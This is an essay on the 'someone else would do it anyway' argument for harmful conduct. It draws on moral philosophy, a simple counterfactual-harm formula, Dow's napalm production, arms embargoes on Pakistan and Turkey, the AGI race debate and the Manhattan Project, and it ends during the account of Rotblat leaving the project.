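# "If we don't, a competitor will": inevitability and replacement arguments for hazardous conduct

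## What does "if we don't, a competitor will" claim?

A shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to a fourteen-year-old tells the child's mother that the shop across the road would have sold them anyway. This is the replacement argument, which claims that doing something harmful is acceptable because another actor would do it if we refused. Writers on ethics and economics also call it the replaceability, no-difference, inconsequence or market substitution argument. People in far more dangerous trades rely on it too. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short web essay from Butterflies and Wheels, opens with Tony Blair, then British prime minister, arguing in July 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". In 2014, after Hong Kong's riot police had used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, the foreign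 secretary, Philip Hammond, said that Hong Kong could buy it from the United States. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* examines his reply at length. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who makes the same argument about his research on chemical and biological weapons.

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

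1. The act is harmful.
2. If we refuse, someone else will do it.
3. So refusing prevents none of the harm.
4. An act is permissible if refusing to do it would prevent none of the harm.
5. So the act is permissible.

Anyone who uses the argument concedes that the act is harmful; a shopkeeper who thought cigarettes were good for children would not need it to justify selling to them. What remains open to dispute is the factual premise that someone else will step in, and the moral inference that we may act if refusing would prevent nothing. Sales records, rivals' capacity and market behaviour are relevant to the premise but not to the inference, which would be just as sound or doubtful if replacement were certain.

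Butterflies and Wheels describes a case where replacement is certain and the moral step still looks wrong. Three young men come across an old man on his own. One is determined to rob him, and the others cannot talk him out of it. If one of the others robs him instead, the old man loses nothing he would have kept, yet hardly anyone would call the robber blameless. The essay also claims that even consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must reject the argument, because an act with bad results is wrong whoever else would have done it. This claim is too quick, because consequentialists normally compare an act with its alternatives, and Christensen grants that they struggle to condemn an act whose outcome would have happened anyway. The moral step is therefore disputed, and market data cannot settle it. Glover and Bernard Williams took up the dispute in the 1970s.

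### Four versions

People who argue this way often combine several claims. "It's coming anyway, and better us than them" contains at least three, and each needs its own evidence.

The shopkeeper is making the plain replacement argument. He claims only that his sale did no extra harm, not that it did any good. To support this, he has to show that the other shop would almost certainly have sold the child just as many cigarettes, just as soon. Christensen notes that politicians usually talk about the benefits of an arms sale when they can point to some, so the plain version tends to come up when the seller has little else to offer.

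The better-us argument goes further, claiming that we should do the hazardous thing because whoever replaced us would do it more harmfully. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who becomes a petrochemical engineer in order to give away most of her salary. Somebody will fill the post whether or not she takes it, and since she cares about the climate and the typical applicant does not, she might even cause lower emissions than her replacement. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The argument is usually harder to make than it is for Schindler, whose inefficiency was a specific difference from what a replacement would have done. A firm that makes the same product at the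 same speed as its rivals has to say what exactly it does better and show that the difference will last; MacAskill himself lists corruption by one's colleagues among the objections to his view. Nobody can consistently make both the better-us argument and the plain one about the same act, because if a rival would do just as much harm as we do, we are no better than the rival.

The shopkeeper's competitor would only have made the same sale. In the race argument, a rival's getting there first would itself be a grave harm, which we must act to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) sets out what this argument assumes when applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while competitors do not will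 gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is already racing or likely to start. These assumptions support racing only on grounds of national self-interest. The claim that a country *morally* ought to race also requires that its victory be much better for the world than a rival's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that a victory by democracies would be better in this way than one by authoritarian states.

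Supporters of racing also tend to assume that it is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as a prisoner's dilemma, using numbers only to rank the outcomes. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then argue that racing brings far greater risks than its supporters admit and that the winner may not achieve domination, so they give a lone racer 3 and two racers 1 each. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on the revised numbers, a racer still does as well as an abstainer if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). Their case against racing therefore depends mostly on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

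People can also use the race argument to justify very large risks, because the alternative looks so bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The last claim is inevitability, that a technology will arrive whatever any actor, or all actors together, decide. People easily move to this claim from the plain version, "a rival will", but the plain version is about what happens when one actor refuses, while inevitability is about what happens when all of them do. Suppose ten firms can each make a nerve agent, and any nine of them could cover the tenth's output. Each firm can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, but if all ten refuse, no nerve agent is made. Evidence that a competitor is ready to step in therefore does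 not prove inevitability, which would also require evidence that laws, treaties and shared refusals would fail.

### Justification or excuse, foresight or hindsight

The shopkeeper's reply to the mother may mean that he did nothing wrong, or that he did wrong but she should not be too hard on him. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished these two defences in *A Plea for Excuses*, a paper from the 1950s. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "Yes, but a row was about to break out" is a justification and "Yes, but there was a wasp" is an excuse.

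The replacement argument can be offered as a justification, which would make the sale permissible, or as an excuse, which would leave the sale wrong but reduce the seller's blame. Many philosophers hold that an excuse removes blame altogether, but Sliwa (2020), in *Excuse without Exculpation*, argues that excuses come in degrees, as a migraine is a better reason for missing a friend's party than a slight headache. If she is right, "someone else would have done it" could reduce blame slightly without removing it. Ordinary judgement seems to allow for this. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, report that how easily someone else could have taken a person's place affects how responsible people hold that person. Butterflies and Wheels allows that threats may soften our verdict on those who commit atrocities, but not that the presence of willing substitutes does.

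Only the justification can help a company decide what to do next. An excuse presupposes that the act is wrong, and nobody can sensibly plan to do something wrong on the grounds that they will have an excuse for it.

The argument is also ambiguous about time. Christensen distinguishes a retrospective version (the sale made no difference, so it was permissible) from a prospective one (the sale probably will make no difference, so it is permissible). The versions differ in the evidence they appeal to, regardless of when someone speaks. Hammond defended the tear-gas sales afterwards, but he may have meant that officials had good reason beforehand to expect them to make no difference.

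The evidence about whether a competitor would make the sale can be misleading. In one of Christensen's cases, an exporter has strong evidence that no other supplier is offering a repressive state the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. He sells them anyway and later learns that others were offering them all along. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's distinction between two senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong given knowledge of all the morally relevant facts, and wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the available evidence supports were true. If making no difference is enough to make a sale permissible, the exporter's sale was wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not in the fact-relative sense. He was only lucky that others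 were offering the weapons, and that is a poor defence for selling them.

In another case, the evidence does indicate that the sale would make no difference, but the official who approves it never looks at that evidence. Christensen thinks that she too appears to act wrongly, because she should have started by presuming that the sale would make a difference. People buy weapons to affect others, and they usually choose a particular supplier only if it offers something the rest do not, such as a lower price or better quality. The same presumption applies well beyond arms sales. If a company tells customers that nobody else can match its product, it needs to explain why it tells critics that anybody could replace it.

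To rebut the presumption in advance, the seller needs to know how much the buyer wants and when, what other suppliers could deliver by then and at what price, and whether those suppliers' governments might refuse or revoke the licences. Sometimes a government has not even collected the information about its own exports. In July 2015 Britain issued an open licence that let a firm sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Christensen points out that a government cannot claim to know its exports make no difference if it does not know how much it has allowed to leave the country.

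### How much harm does refusing prevent?

Estimates of this kind are easier to check as arithmetic. Let *H* be the harm if we act and *H′* the harm if a replacement acts in our place. Let *r* be the replacement rate, which is the probability that others would do what we decline to do, or the share of our output that they would supply. The difference we make by acting, also called the counterfactual harm, is then

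*H* − *r* × *H′*

A positive result is the harm that refusing would prevent. A negative result means that refusing would make things worse. MacAskill uses the same subtraction for good deeds. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the person hired in her place would save nine, her taking the job saves one more life a week.

Take *H* = 100 and *r* = 0.9. If the replacement would do the same harm as we would (*H′* = 100), refusing prevents 100 − 90 = 10, which matters a great deal if the units are deaths. So the conclusion that refusing prevents nothing can be false even when the factual premise is mostly true. The meaning of the 10 depends on what *r* measures. If others would make up 90 per cent of our output, refusing reliably prevents 10. If instead there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody replaces us completely, refusing prevents nothing in nine cases out of ten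 and the whole 100 in the tenth, so 10 is only the average. Afterwards we see only one of those outcomes, and a seller who turned out to be replaceable may take it as proof that selling never risked adding to the harm.

If the replacement is more harmful, with *H′* = 130, the sum becomes 100 − 117 = −17, and refusing makes things worse by 17. This is the better-us argument, and it holds only if the replacement is sufficiently worse. At a replacement rate of 0.9, the rival has to be at least 11 per cent more harmful than we are before refusing makes things worse, and at 0.5 it has to be more than twice as harmful.

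The formula is a first approximation, and a single figure for *r* can omit the effects of delay and price. Asking only whether another seller exists omits them too. If a rival takes two years to fill the gap, people are spared two years of harm, even if the rival eventually supplies every unit. Christensen gives the example of Britain and the United States both offering weapons to Bahrain, with Britain the cheaper. Had Britain refused, Bahrain could still have bought the same weapons, but it would have had less money left for others. An extra seller can also push prices down, which lets a regime buy more in total.

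Of the formula's omissions, our own effect on *r* is the hardest to repair. The formula treats the replacement rate as a fact about other people, but their choices may depend on ours. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its opponents that they must race too, while one that holds back can still use deterrence or offers of cooperation to keep them from racing. They take no position on how to respond to an opponent who is certain to race regardless, because they do not think any real opponent is. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a related point about companies that might mistreat digital emulations of human brains for fear of falling behind. If every company acts on that fear, together they create the competition that each was afraid of.

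Suppose that our refusal lowers the replacement rate from 0.9 to 0.6. With an equally harmful replacement, refusing then prevents 40 instead of 10. With the more harmful replacement, it prevents 22 instead of adding 17, so a fairly modest influence on others is enough to reverse the better-us argument. The influence may be weaker than that, and a rival might take our restraint as its chance to get ahead, in which case *r* rises. How far others follow is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on who refuses. A small supplier among dozens may influence nobody. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* assigns the technological front runner a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race, and the front runner's restraint is also what other companies are most likely to notice.

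## What happened when weapons suppliers stepped aside?

If the replacement argument is factually right, other suppliers should make up the loss whenever one stops. Weapons suppliers have stopped often enough to test this, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government intervened. Dow Chemical made napalm for the Vietnam War until 1969, when another manufacturer took over. The United States has cut off arms to Pakistan and Turkey at various times, and neither country found a full substitute.

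### Dow and napalm

Napalm is a petrol-based jelly that sticks to whatever it lands on and burns it. Chemists at Harvard developed it in 1942, and American bombers dropped it on Japanese cities during the Second World War. By 1965 the US Air Force had a new formulation, napalm B, whose main ingredients included the plastic polystyrene. Propes's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local newspaper's look back at the period, reports that the Pentagon asked all 17 American makers of polystyrene to bid for the work, and Dow was one of the winners. The contract was so small that Dow's senior managers apparently did not know about it when the company signed.

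Within two years the other producers had dropped out. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes their withdrawal to protests and bad publicity. Dow's president wrote only, in 1967, that there had been other producers and that Dow was now the sole one. *Nonviolent Program to Stop Napalm Production*, an internal Quaker Action Group memo on how to protest against Dow, noted that the US Army listed about ten primary and secondary suppliers of napalm B, although the New York Times had just described Dow as the only one. Some of the ten may have supplied ingredients or parts. The safest description is probably TIME's, from the autumn of 1967, that Dow made "virtually all" of the napalm American forces were using in Vietnam.

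Demonstrations against Dow began in 1966 and spread after *Ramparts* magazine published colour photographs of napalm victims in January 1967. At Harvard that autumn, 250 students shut one of Dow's laboratory directors in a conference room for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin in Madison, police with clubs broke up a sit-in against Dow's recruiters. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* counts 75 injured protesters and ten injured officers. Other opponents boycotted Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic food wrap. In March 1969 nine people broke into the company's Washington office, threw files out of a fourth-floor window and poured blood on the furniture, according to the Zinn Education Project's *DC 9 Protest Dow Chemical Production of Napalm*.

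Dow's directors considered at least twice whether to keep supplying napalm. When the protests started, they reviewed the original decision and decided to continue. In May 1968, opponents of the war gave the board a lecture on what napalm does to people, and the board then voted to renew the contract.

A year later Dow was no longer making napalm. TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that the company's contract had expired in May 1969 and that it had quietly stopped production. So few people knew this that students at Notre Dame had just locked up a Dow recruiter to protest against napalm.

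Accounts differ on why Dow stopped making napalm. Propes, writing fifty years later, says that Dow gave up the contract because of the bad publicity, but he names no source. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives June 1969 as the date and says that Dow lost its bid to continue. This account has contemporary support from a New York Times article that November, headlined "Napalm Bid Lost, Dow Still Target". Both accounts may be partly true, since a company that wants to drop a contract without saying so can quote a high price for the next one. The legal scholar Sarah Haan points out in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism* that production ended at about the time of the first shareholders' meeting that could have voted on napalm. She thinks that public controversy and shareholder pressure almost certainly influenced Dow, though Dow never admitted it. The timing is suggestive at most,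 because the contract was due to end at some point anyway.

The new supplier was Diamond Plastics, a subsidiary of the American Electric Company with a factory in nearby Long Beach. That December a protester brought a roasting pan of napalm to the Long Beach city council, lit it at the lectern and nearly set fire to city hall. AIER, an American economic research institute, notes that napalm was still falling on Vietnam in 1972.

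### What Dow's president argued

Herbert Doan, Dow's president, explained why the company made napalm in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, a 1967 article in its magazine. His main reason is that Dow has a duty to produce what American soldiers need in wartime when it can. In a statement of August 1966, which the Quaker Action Group quotes, the company called this "simple good citizenship", and Doan told TIME that principle was at stake rather than money. In the article, Doan does not argue that another company would make napalm if Dow refused.

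Protesters had compared Dow to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they were only following orders. Doan rejected the comparison, saying that the American government, unlike Hitler's, represented and responded to its people. He said Dow had made its own moral judgement of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He added that Dow would withdraw its support if despotic leaders took over, and that it was willing to stand judgement if history proved it wrong. In Austin's terms, this is a justification and not an excuse, because Doan accepts responsibility for the decision and defends it.

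He also disputes the harm, whereas someone relying on the replacement argument would have to concede it. He quotes Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who denied that American forces used napalm indiscriminately, and soldiers who wrote to say that it had saved many American lives.

One of those letters comes fairly close to saying that refusing would be pointless. An enlisted man wrote that the war would not end if companies like Dow refused to make napalm and other supplies. But a refusal could still have reduced the amount of napalm used, even if the war continued. Doan's other letters suggest that refusing would have mattered. If napalm was saving soldiers' lives, more soldiers would have died if a refusal had left the army short of it. Doan's appeal to duty is also strongest if nobody else could have filled the order. Being the only producer therefore strengthened his defence, though it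 would have weakened an argument that another company would make napalm if Dow didn't.

Doan used Dow's sales figures to show that profit was not the motive. Napalm had brought in about $5 million in the previous year, less than half of one per cent of the company's sales, and he expected the share to halve in 1967. TIME's estimate for 1967 was somewhat higher, at just over $5 million for the year so far, but this was still a small sum for Dow. Only about 100 of its 35,000 employees worked on napalm. Dow could therefore easily have afforded to stop, so it could not argue, as companies in competitive markets sometimes can, that refusing would ruin it and change nothing else.

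The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of health workers from the civil rights movement, had received five Dow shares as a gift. In March 1968 it asked for a shareholder vote on a resolution that Dow should sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on human beings. The committee objected mainly on humanitarian grounds, but it added that napalm was making it harder for Dow to recruit able graduates and was hurting its business abroad. (Doan had claimed that sales were unaffected and that interviews with students were up.) Dow replied that choosing customers was a job for management, so the committee revised its resolution to say that the company should not make napalm.

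Dow refused to circulate either version to shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American companies' dealings with their shareholders, did not object. The committee took the commission to court. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Edward Tamm (1970) noted that two of Dow's arguments were hard to reconcile: that its choice of products was a matter of ordinary business, and that the proposal was a political cause. Dow's managers had said repeatedly, including in company publications, that they made napalm in spite of business considerations. Tamm thought that managers needed freedom to run a business from day to day, but that this gave them no right to keep their own moral and political decision from shareholders. His court sent the case back to the commission for a better explanation. The commission appealed,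 and in 1972 the Supreme Court declared the dispute moot, which undid the committee's victory.

### How replaceable was Dow?

In 1967 the Pentagon had no other napalm producer of any size, but that does not show that no other company could have started making it. Another company was doing so by the end of 1969. Napalm B was simple to make from little more than benzene, petrol and polystyrene, and 16 other American companies had been making the polystyrene in 1965. The US government could also put pressure on reluctant firms, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows it to require companies to accept defence orders. Even the Medical Committee accepted that its ban would be subject to the Act.

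A new producer would still have needed time. The New York Times reported in December 1967 that American aircraft were dropping about 1,500 tons of napalm on South Vietnam in an average month. Suppose that Dow had stopped then, that its replacement had taken three months to reach full production, and that the armed forces had held no stocks. The aircraft would have dropped about 4,500 tons less. The true reduction might have been much smaller, because armies do keep stocks. Other weapons might also have replaced some of the napalm. The Quaker memo concedes that bullets kill people just as dead and that high explosive takes off an arm as effectively as napalm burns it off. Its author chose napalm because he thought the burns would shock the public.

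The 1969 handover is good evidence that Dow was replaceable in the long run, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if Dow had refused in 1966 or 1967. Dow left when its contract ran out and the government was choosing a supplier anyway, whereas a company that refuses halfway through a contract leaves a gap that nobody has planned for. We also don't know from the handover alone whether the Long Beach factory matched Dow's output or price.

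Dow replaced each producer that withdrew before 1967. Those producers could fairly have said that their refusals saved nobody, but together they left the Pentagon relying on a single supplier, whose refusal would have mattered far more than any of theirs. The replacement rate a company faces depends partly on how many others have already refused, and it can fall sharply when few suppliers remain. A company that judges its refusal by how many competitors it has today will miss how that refusal could make later ones matter more.

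In their memo, the activists wrote that driving Dow out of the napalm business would inconvenience the government and set a precedent, so that the next company would give in a little more easily because it would lose less face. They did not claim that this would end napalm production, but they hoped to make it less likely that another company would take over the work. Diamond Plastics still took over the contract, even though it had made Dow notorious. This was not a fair test of the precedent, though, because Dow lost a bid and left so quietly that its departure could hardly influence anyone, rather than telling its competitors that the work was wrong. The events of 1969 don't show whether other firms would have hesitated if Dow had refused in public in 1967, or whether one would have volunteered within the week.

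### Governments that sell arms

Politicians use the replacement argument more openly than Doan did. Christensen, citing Glover, notes that people used it to defend arms transfers to South Africa under apartheid. Christensen's shorter piece, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, repeats an allegation that Prince Charles used it to defend his appearance at an arms fair in Dubai. When Hammond defended the sale of tear gas to Hong Kong in 2014, he called the British origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point". The Trump administration made the same argument in 2019, after Congress voted to halt weapons deliveries to the Saudis and the Emiratis, according to Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*.

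Hammond claimed that Hong Kong's protesters would have faced the same gas from another source. In Washington, the phrase usually expresses a fear that countries unable to buy weapons from the United States will buy them from a rival and drift into its sphere of influence. In this argument, as in the better-us argument, the replacement is supposed to make things worse. But the harm is to American interests, and the people on whom the buyer uses the weapons may be no worse off.

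Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) does not deny that buyers can switch suppliers, but argues that switching is expensive and disruptive. A buyer first has to find a comparable weapon. Manufacturers all over the world make small arms to much the same standard, but very few countries can build advanced fighter aircraft. The buyer then needs spare parts, new training and maintenance, and a way to make the new equipment work with the old. If the original supplier takes offence, it may stop servicing what it has already sold. A country that pays for its weapons with American grants may find that no other government is as generous. Switching is riskiest for a country that expects to fight soon, because its forces would be out of action while they convert.

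How much pressure the supplier applies also matters. A complete embargo may force the buyer to either change its behaviour or find another supplier, but switching is less likely to be worth the trouble over a narrow suspension or a specific condition.

The United States repeatedly cut or suspended military assistance to Pakistan, notably after revelations about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. Pakistan's purchases from China jumped during these periods, but China could fill the gap only partly because it then offered mostly small arms and less sophisticated equipment. Purchases from the Soviet Union, the only supplier with equipment as advanced as America's, stayed negligible because changing sides in the Cold War was so difficult. China now exports modern aircraft and makes the JF-17 fighter jointly with Pakistan. The argument that someone else would sell Pakistan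 an equivalent aircraft would therefore have been much weaker in 1980 than it is today. Even so, Pakistan has made some narrow concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s supplied and in service.

Turkey eventually replaced its lost American supplies partly by making weapons itself. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975, after Turkey had occupied part of Cyprus, and the Turkish armed forces ran severely short of supplies until it ended in 1978. The shortage persuaded Turkey to invest in its own arms industry. It has since cut the imported share of its equipment from 70 per cent to 30 and become a significant exporter. The embargo did deprive Turkey of weapons for three years, contrary to what the replacement argument would lead us to expect, but counting only that effect would overstate what the refusal achieved, because it also helped to create a new supplier.

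Turkey's later dispute with the United States went differently. After Turkey bought the S-400 air defence system from Russia, the United States expelled it from the programme to build the F-35 fighter. Turkey threatened to buy Russian fighters instead, but it kept asking for American F-16s, of which it was already the largest foreign operator. By 2022 it had still not switched on the S-400, for fear of further sanctions. When it could not buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, though some of those in the EU suspended their own transfers after Turkey attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria. Another supplier is much less likely to step in when the obvious alternatives are allies who can agree on a policy.

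Two case studies cannot establish a general replacement rate, and the Stimson researchers call for large quantitative studies of how buyers respond. Their evidence also mainly covers who sold what. To know whether a suspension spared anyone, we would need to know how the buyer's use of force changed. Turkey continued its operations in Iraq and Syria.

Switching suppliers is far harder for fighter jets than for tear gas. Police forces do not need a decade of retraining to use a different brand of grenade. Hammond's factual claim may therefore hold up fairly well against the Stimson analysis, which is uncomfortable because governments often use cheap, simple equipment against their own citizens. The weak point in his argument is that he treated American supply as fixed, when the US government could refuse licences just as his own could. Britain itself announced in June 2019 that it would license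 no more crowd-control equipment for Hong Kong, although it did not revoke existing licences, and it later imposed an embargo.

The Stimson Center also finds the American argument hard to reconcile with the usual reason for selling arms, which is that sales give the seller influence. A buyer that could easily replace the United States has no need to listen to it. If switching suppliers is hard enough to give Washington leverage, then another seller won't simply step in. A defender could reply that both claims hold to some degree, because a buyer might accept small demands to avoid switching but leave over large ones. That is reasonable, but it makes the replacement rate depend on what Washington asks for, so the argument can't be used equally against every condition. The Center also questions why officials assume Russia or China would gain so much influence from a sale when the United States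 has often gained little from its own.

The American government now has a further motive to sell arms. *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (Fang, 2026) describes an executive order under which revenue from foreign arms sales is meant to help strengthen the American defence industry. If it does, a sale matters even when the buyer would have got identical weapons elsewhere, because the money pays for American production lines instead of a rival's. This benefits the seller, but it is also a reason to doubt that the sale changes nothing, since an industry that has grown on one order can fill the next one faster.

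### Can a sale do harm if it adds no weapons?

Christensen has a reply to the replacement argument that does not depend on prices and is meant to work even if the sale adds nothing to what the regime can do. People living under an oppressive government may take a foreign arms sale as a sign that the seller does not care what happens to them. On his view, this insult makes their lives worse, in addition to anything the police do with the weapons. He calls it an *expressed harm*.

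Christensen illustrates expressed harm with a birthday party. Carol is friendly with two colleagues whose employer has suspended them for making homophobic remarks to a new co-worker, Fay. Fay invites Carol to her party, but Carol declines because she will be on holiday. Fay takes this as a homophobic snub. Carol didn't mean it that way, but Fay's interpretation is reasonable and it hurts. Legal theorists had already written about "expressive" harms, which require the agent to really have the offensive attitude but, on some accounts, don't require anyone to feel insulted. An expressed harm, as Christensen defines it, must be experienced by a victim and can occur even if the agent doesn't have the attitude. He defines it this way so that consequentialists will have to count it, since they care about how well people's lives go.

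The definition matters because some sellers might have respectable motives. Christensen distinguishes an unconditional exporter, who sells whether or not the sale will make things worse, from a conditional one, who sells only when he expects it to make no difference. The conditional exporter is not indifferent to the victims, but they cannot see his motives and have little reason to give him the benefit of the doubt when he is arming the people who beat them. Carol can apologise to Fay and suggest meeting another day, but a government would find it harder to show that it is not indifferent. It could point to licences it had refused, but it might have refused those for reasons of national security or to please voters. Christensen suggests that Britain could have given a sizeable share of its tear-gas revenue to Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, though he evidently does not expect any government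 to do this.

A rival's sale would usually express much the same thing. If Britain had refused and an American firm had supplied the gas, the protesters could have drawn the same conclusion about the Americans. Christensen recognizes that a defender of the sale can therefore say that if someone was bound to insult the victims anyway, the insult is as replaceable as the gas. He responds by looking at offers instead of sales. Only one country can make a particular sale, but any number can offer to make it, and they can all invite the regime's officials to their arms fairs. Britain has invited delegations from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to the fair that London hosts every two years. An American invitation does not replace a British one, so each adds another insult.

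This ingenious argument identifies a harm that the replacement argument overlooks, but the size of that harm is less clear. Someone who already knows that nine governments are willing to arm her country's police may hardly notice a tenth. Who the tenth is probably matters more. An offer from a government that professes to support democracy could hurt more than one from a government that nobody expected to care. In that case, a rival's sale would not express quite the same thing, and even the sale itself would add to the harm. Christensen gives reasons to expect that people would feel insulted, but no evidence that they do.

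He also assumes, for simplicity, that the sale brings no additional benefits. On that assumption, even the slightest insult makes selling worse than refusing. In practice, a sale brings the seller revenue, which a consequentialist would have to weigh against the insult. Christensen accepts that expressed harm is not decisive by itself. If the material harm would be the same whether or not it sold, a government could admit the insult and still claim that the benefits outweigh it.

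Another objection is that a government could avoid the insult by selling in secret. Christensen replies that there are strong independent reasons for openness, such as exposing corruption and limiting sales that do cause material harm. He is surely right that secrecy would be a bad policy, but a secret sale is wrong for those other reasons rather than for the insult, because an insult nobody hears of is not an expressed harm.

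Christensen briefly sketches a different objection that would also cover secret sales. A seller who relies on the replacement argument treats other people's misfortune as an opportunity. The victims are vulnerable to their own government, and several foreign suppliers are willing to arm it; the seller takes these facts as permission to make money. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by making it easier to bear, whereas the arms seller helps to inflict it. This objection belongs to deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they do not make the outcome worse. It would explain why it seems wrong to kill a doomed villager for a reward of jellybeans, a case Christensen takes from Victor Tadros. However, Christensen points out that many arms exporters, unlike the killer, do not need anyone to come to harm to get their reward.

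## Why did Manhattan Project scientists continue after Germany was out of the race?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, were inventing a weapon that nobody had, whereas Dow and the arms exporters supplied weapons that others already knew how to make. Many of the scientists joined because of the race argument that if the Allies did not build the bomb first, Hitler would. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no bomb and was not about to get one, yet almost all the scientists carried on.

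### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that a chain reaction of such splittings might make a bomb. One of them was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian Jew who had fled Germany when Hitler came to power. In the summer of 1939 he enlisted Albert Einstein, whose name would carry weight in Washington. Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. As signs of German interest, he mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium.

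These were only hints, but more followed. HistoryNet notes that the Germans had started uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as quick as his own colleagues, which also helped him argue for speeding up the American programme.

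The assumption was still sensible. Germany had excellent physicists and a government that nobody could trust to keep an agreement, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been catastrophic by almost any moral standard. It is hard to think of a case that suits the race argument better.

The Germans, however, were working from much the same physics and had decided by the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They went on doing research but never built the huge factories that a bomb required. The Americans began building such factories at about the time the Germans gave up the idea.

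### What the Allies knew, and when

British intelligence had worked out by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But failing to find a bomb project did not prove that there was none, and Groves said he could not treat the conclusion as final while any definite possibility remained.

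Groves therefore sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe with the advancing armies. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, it captured most of the leading German nuclear scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents. The decisive find came at Strasbourg in November 1944. The German scientists there refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, obtained their papers and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized the remaining materials and people in the spring of 1945.

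Germany dropped out of the race in 1942, but the Allies found out only gradually. Preston (2017) thinks they remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. But senior officials had begun to relax well before that. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that America was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

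The scientists learned at different times that Germany was out of the race. Some at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew by the end of 1944. But a group at the Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the European war. It would be unfair to accuse the Chicago group of continuing after they knew the threat had gone, at least before May 1945. Few people left in May either, though the first bomb test was still two months away.

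### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler, thinking the Germans would not dare use an atomic bomb if the Allies could retaliate. He never intended the Allied bomb to be used, even against Germany.

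The enormous scale of the American effort made Joseph Rotblat doubt almost from the start that Germany could match it. But he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explains in a recollection included in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life. Over dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat admits in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article about leaving the project, that he may not have the exact words. The remark shocked him because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. When he learned at the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home.

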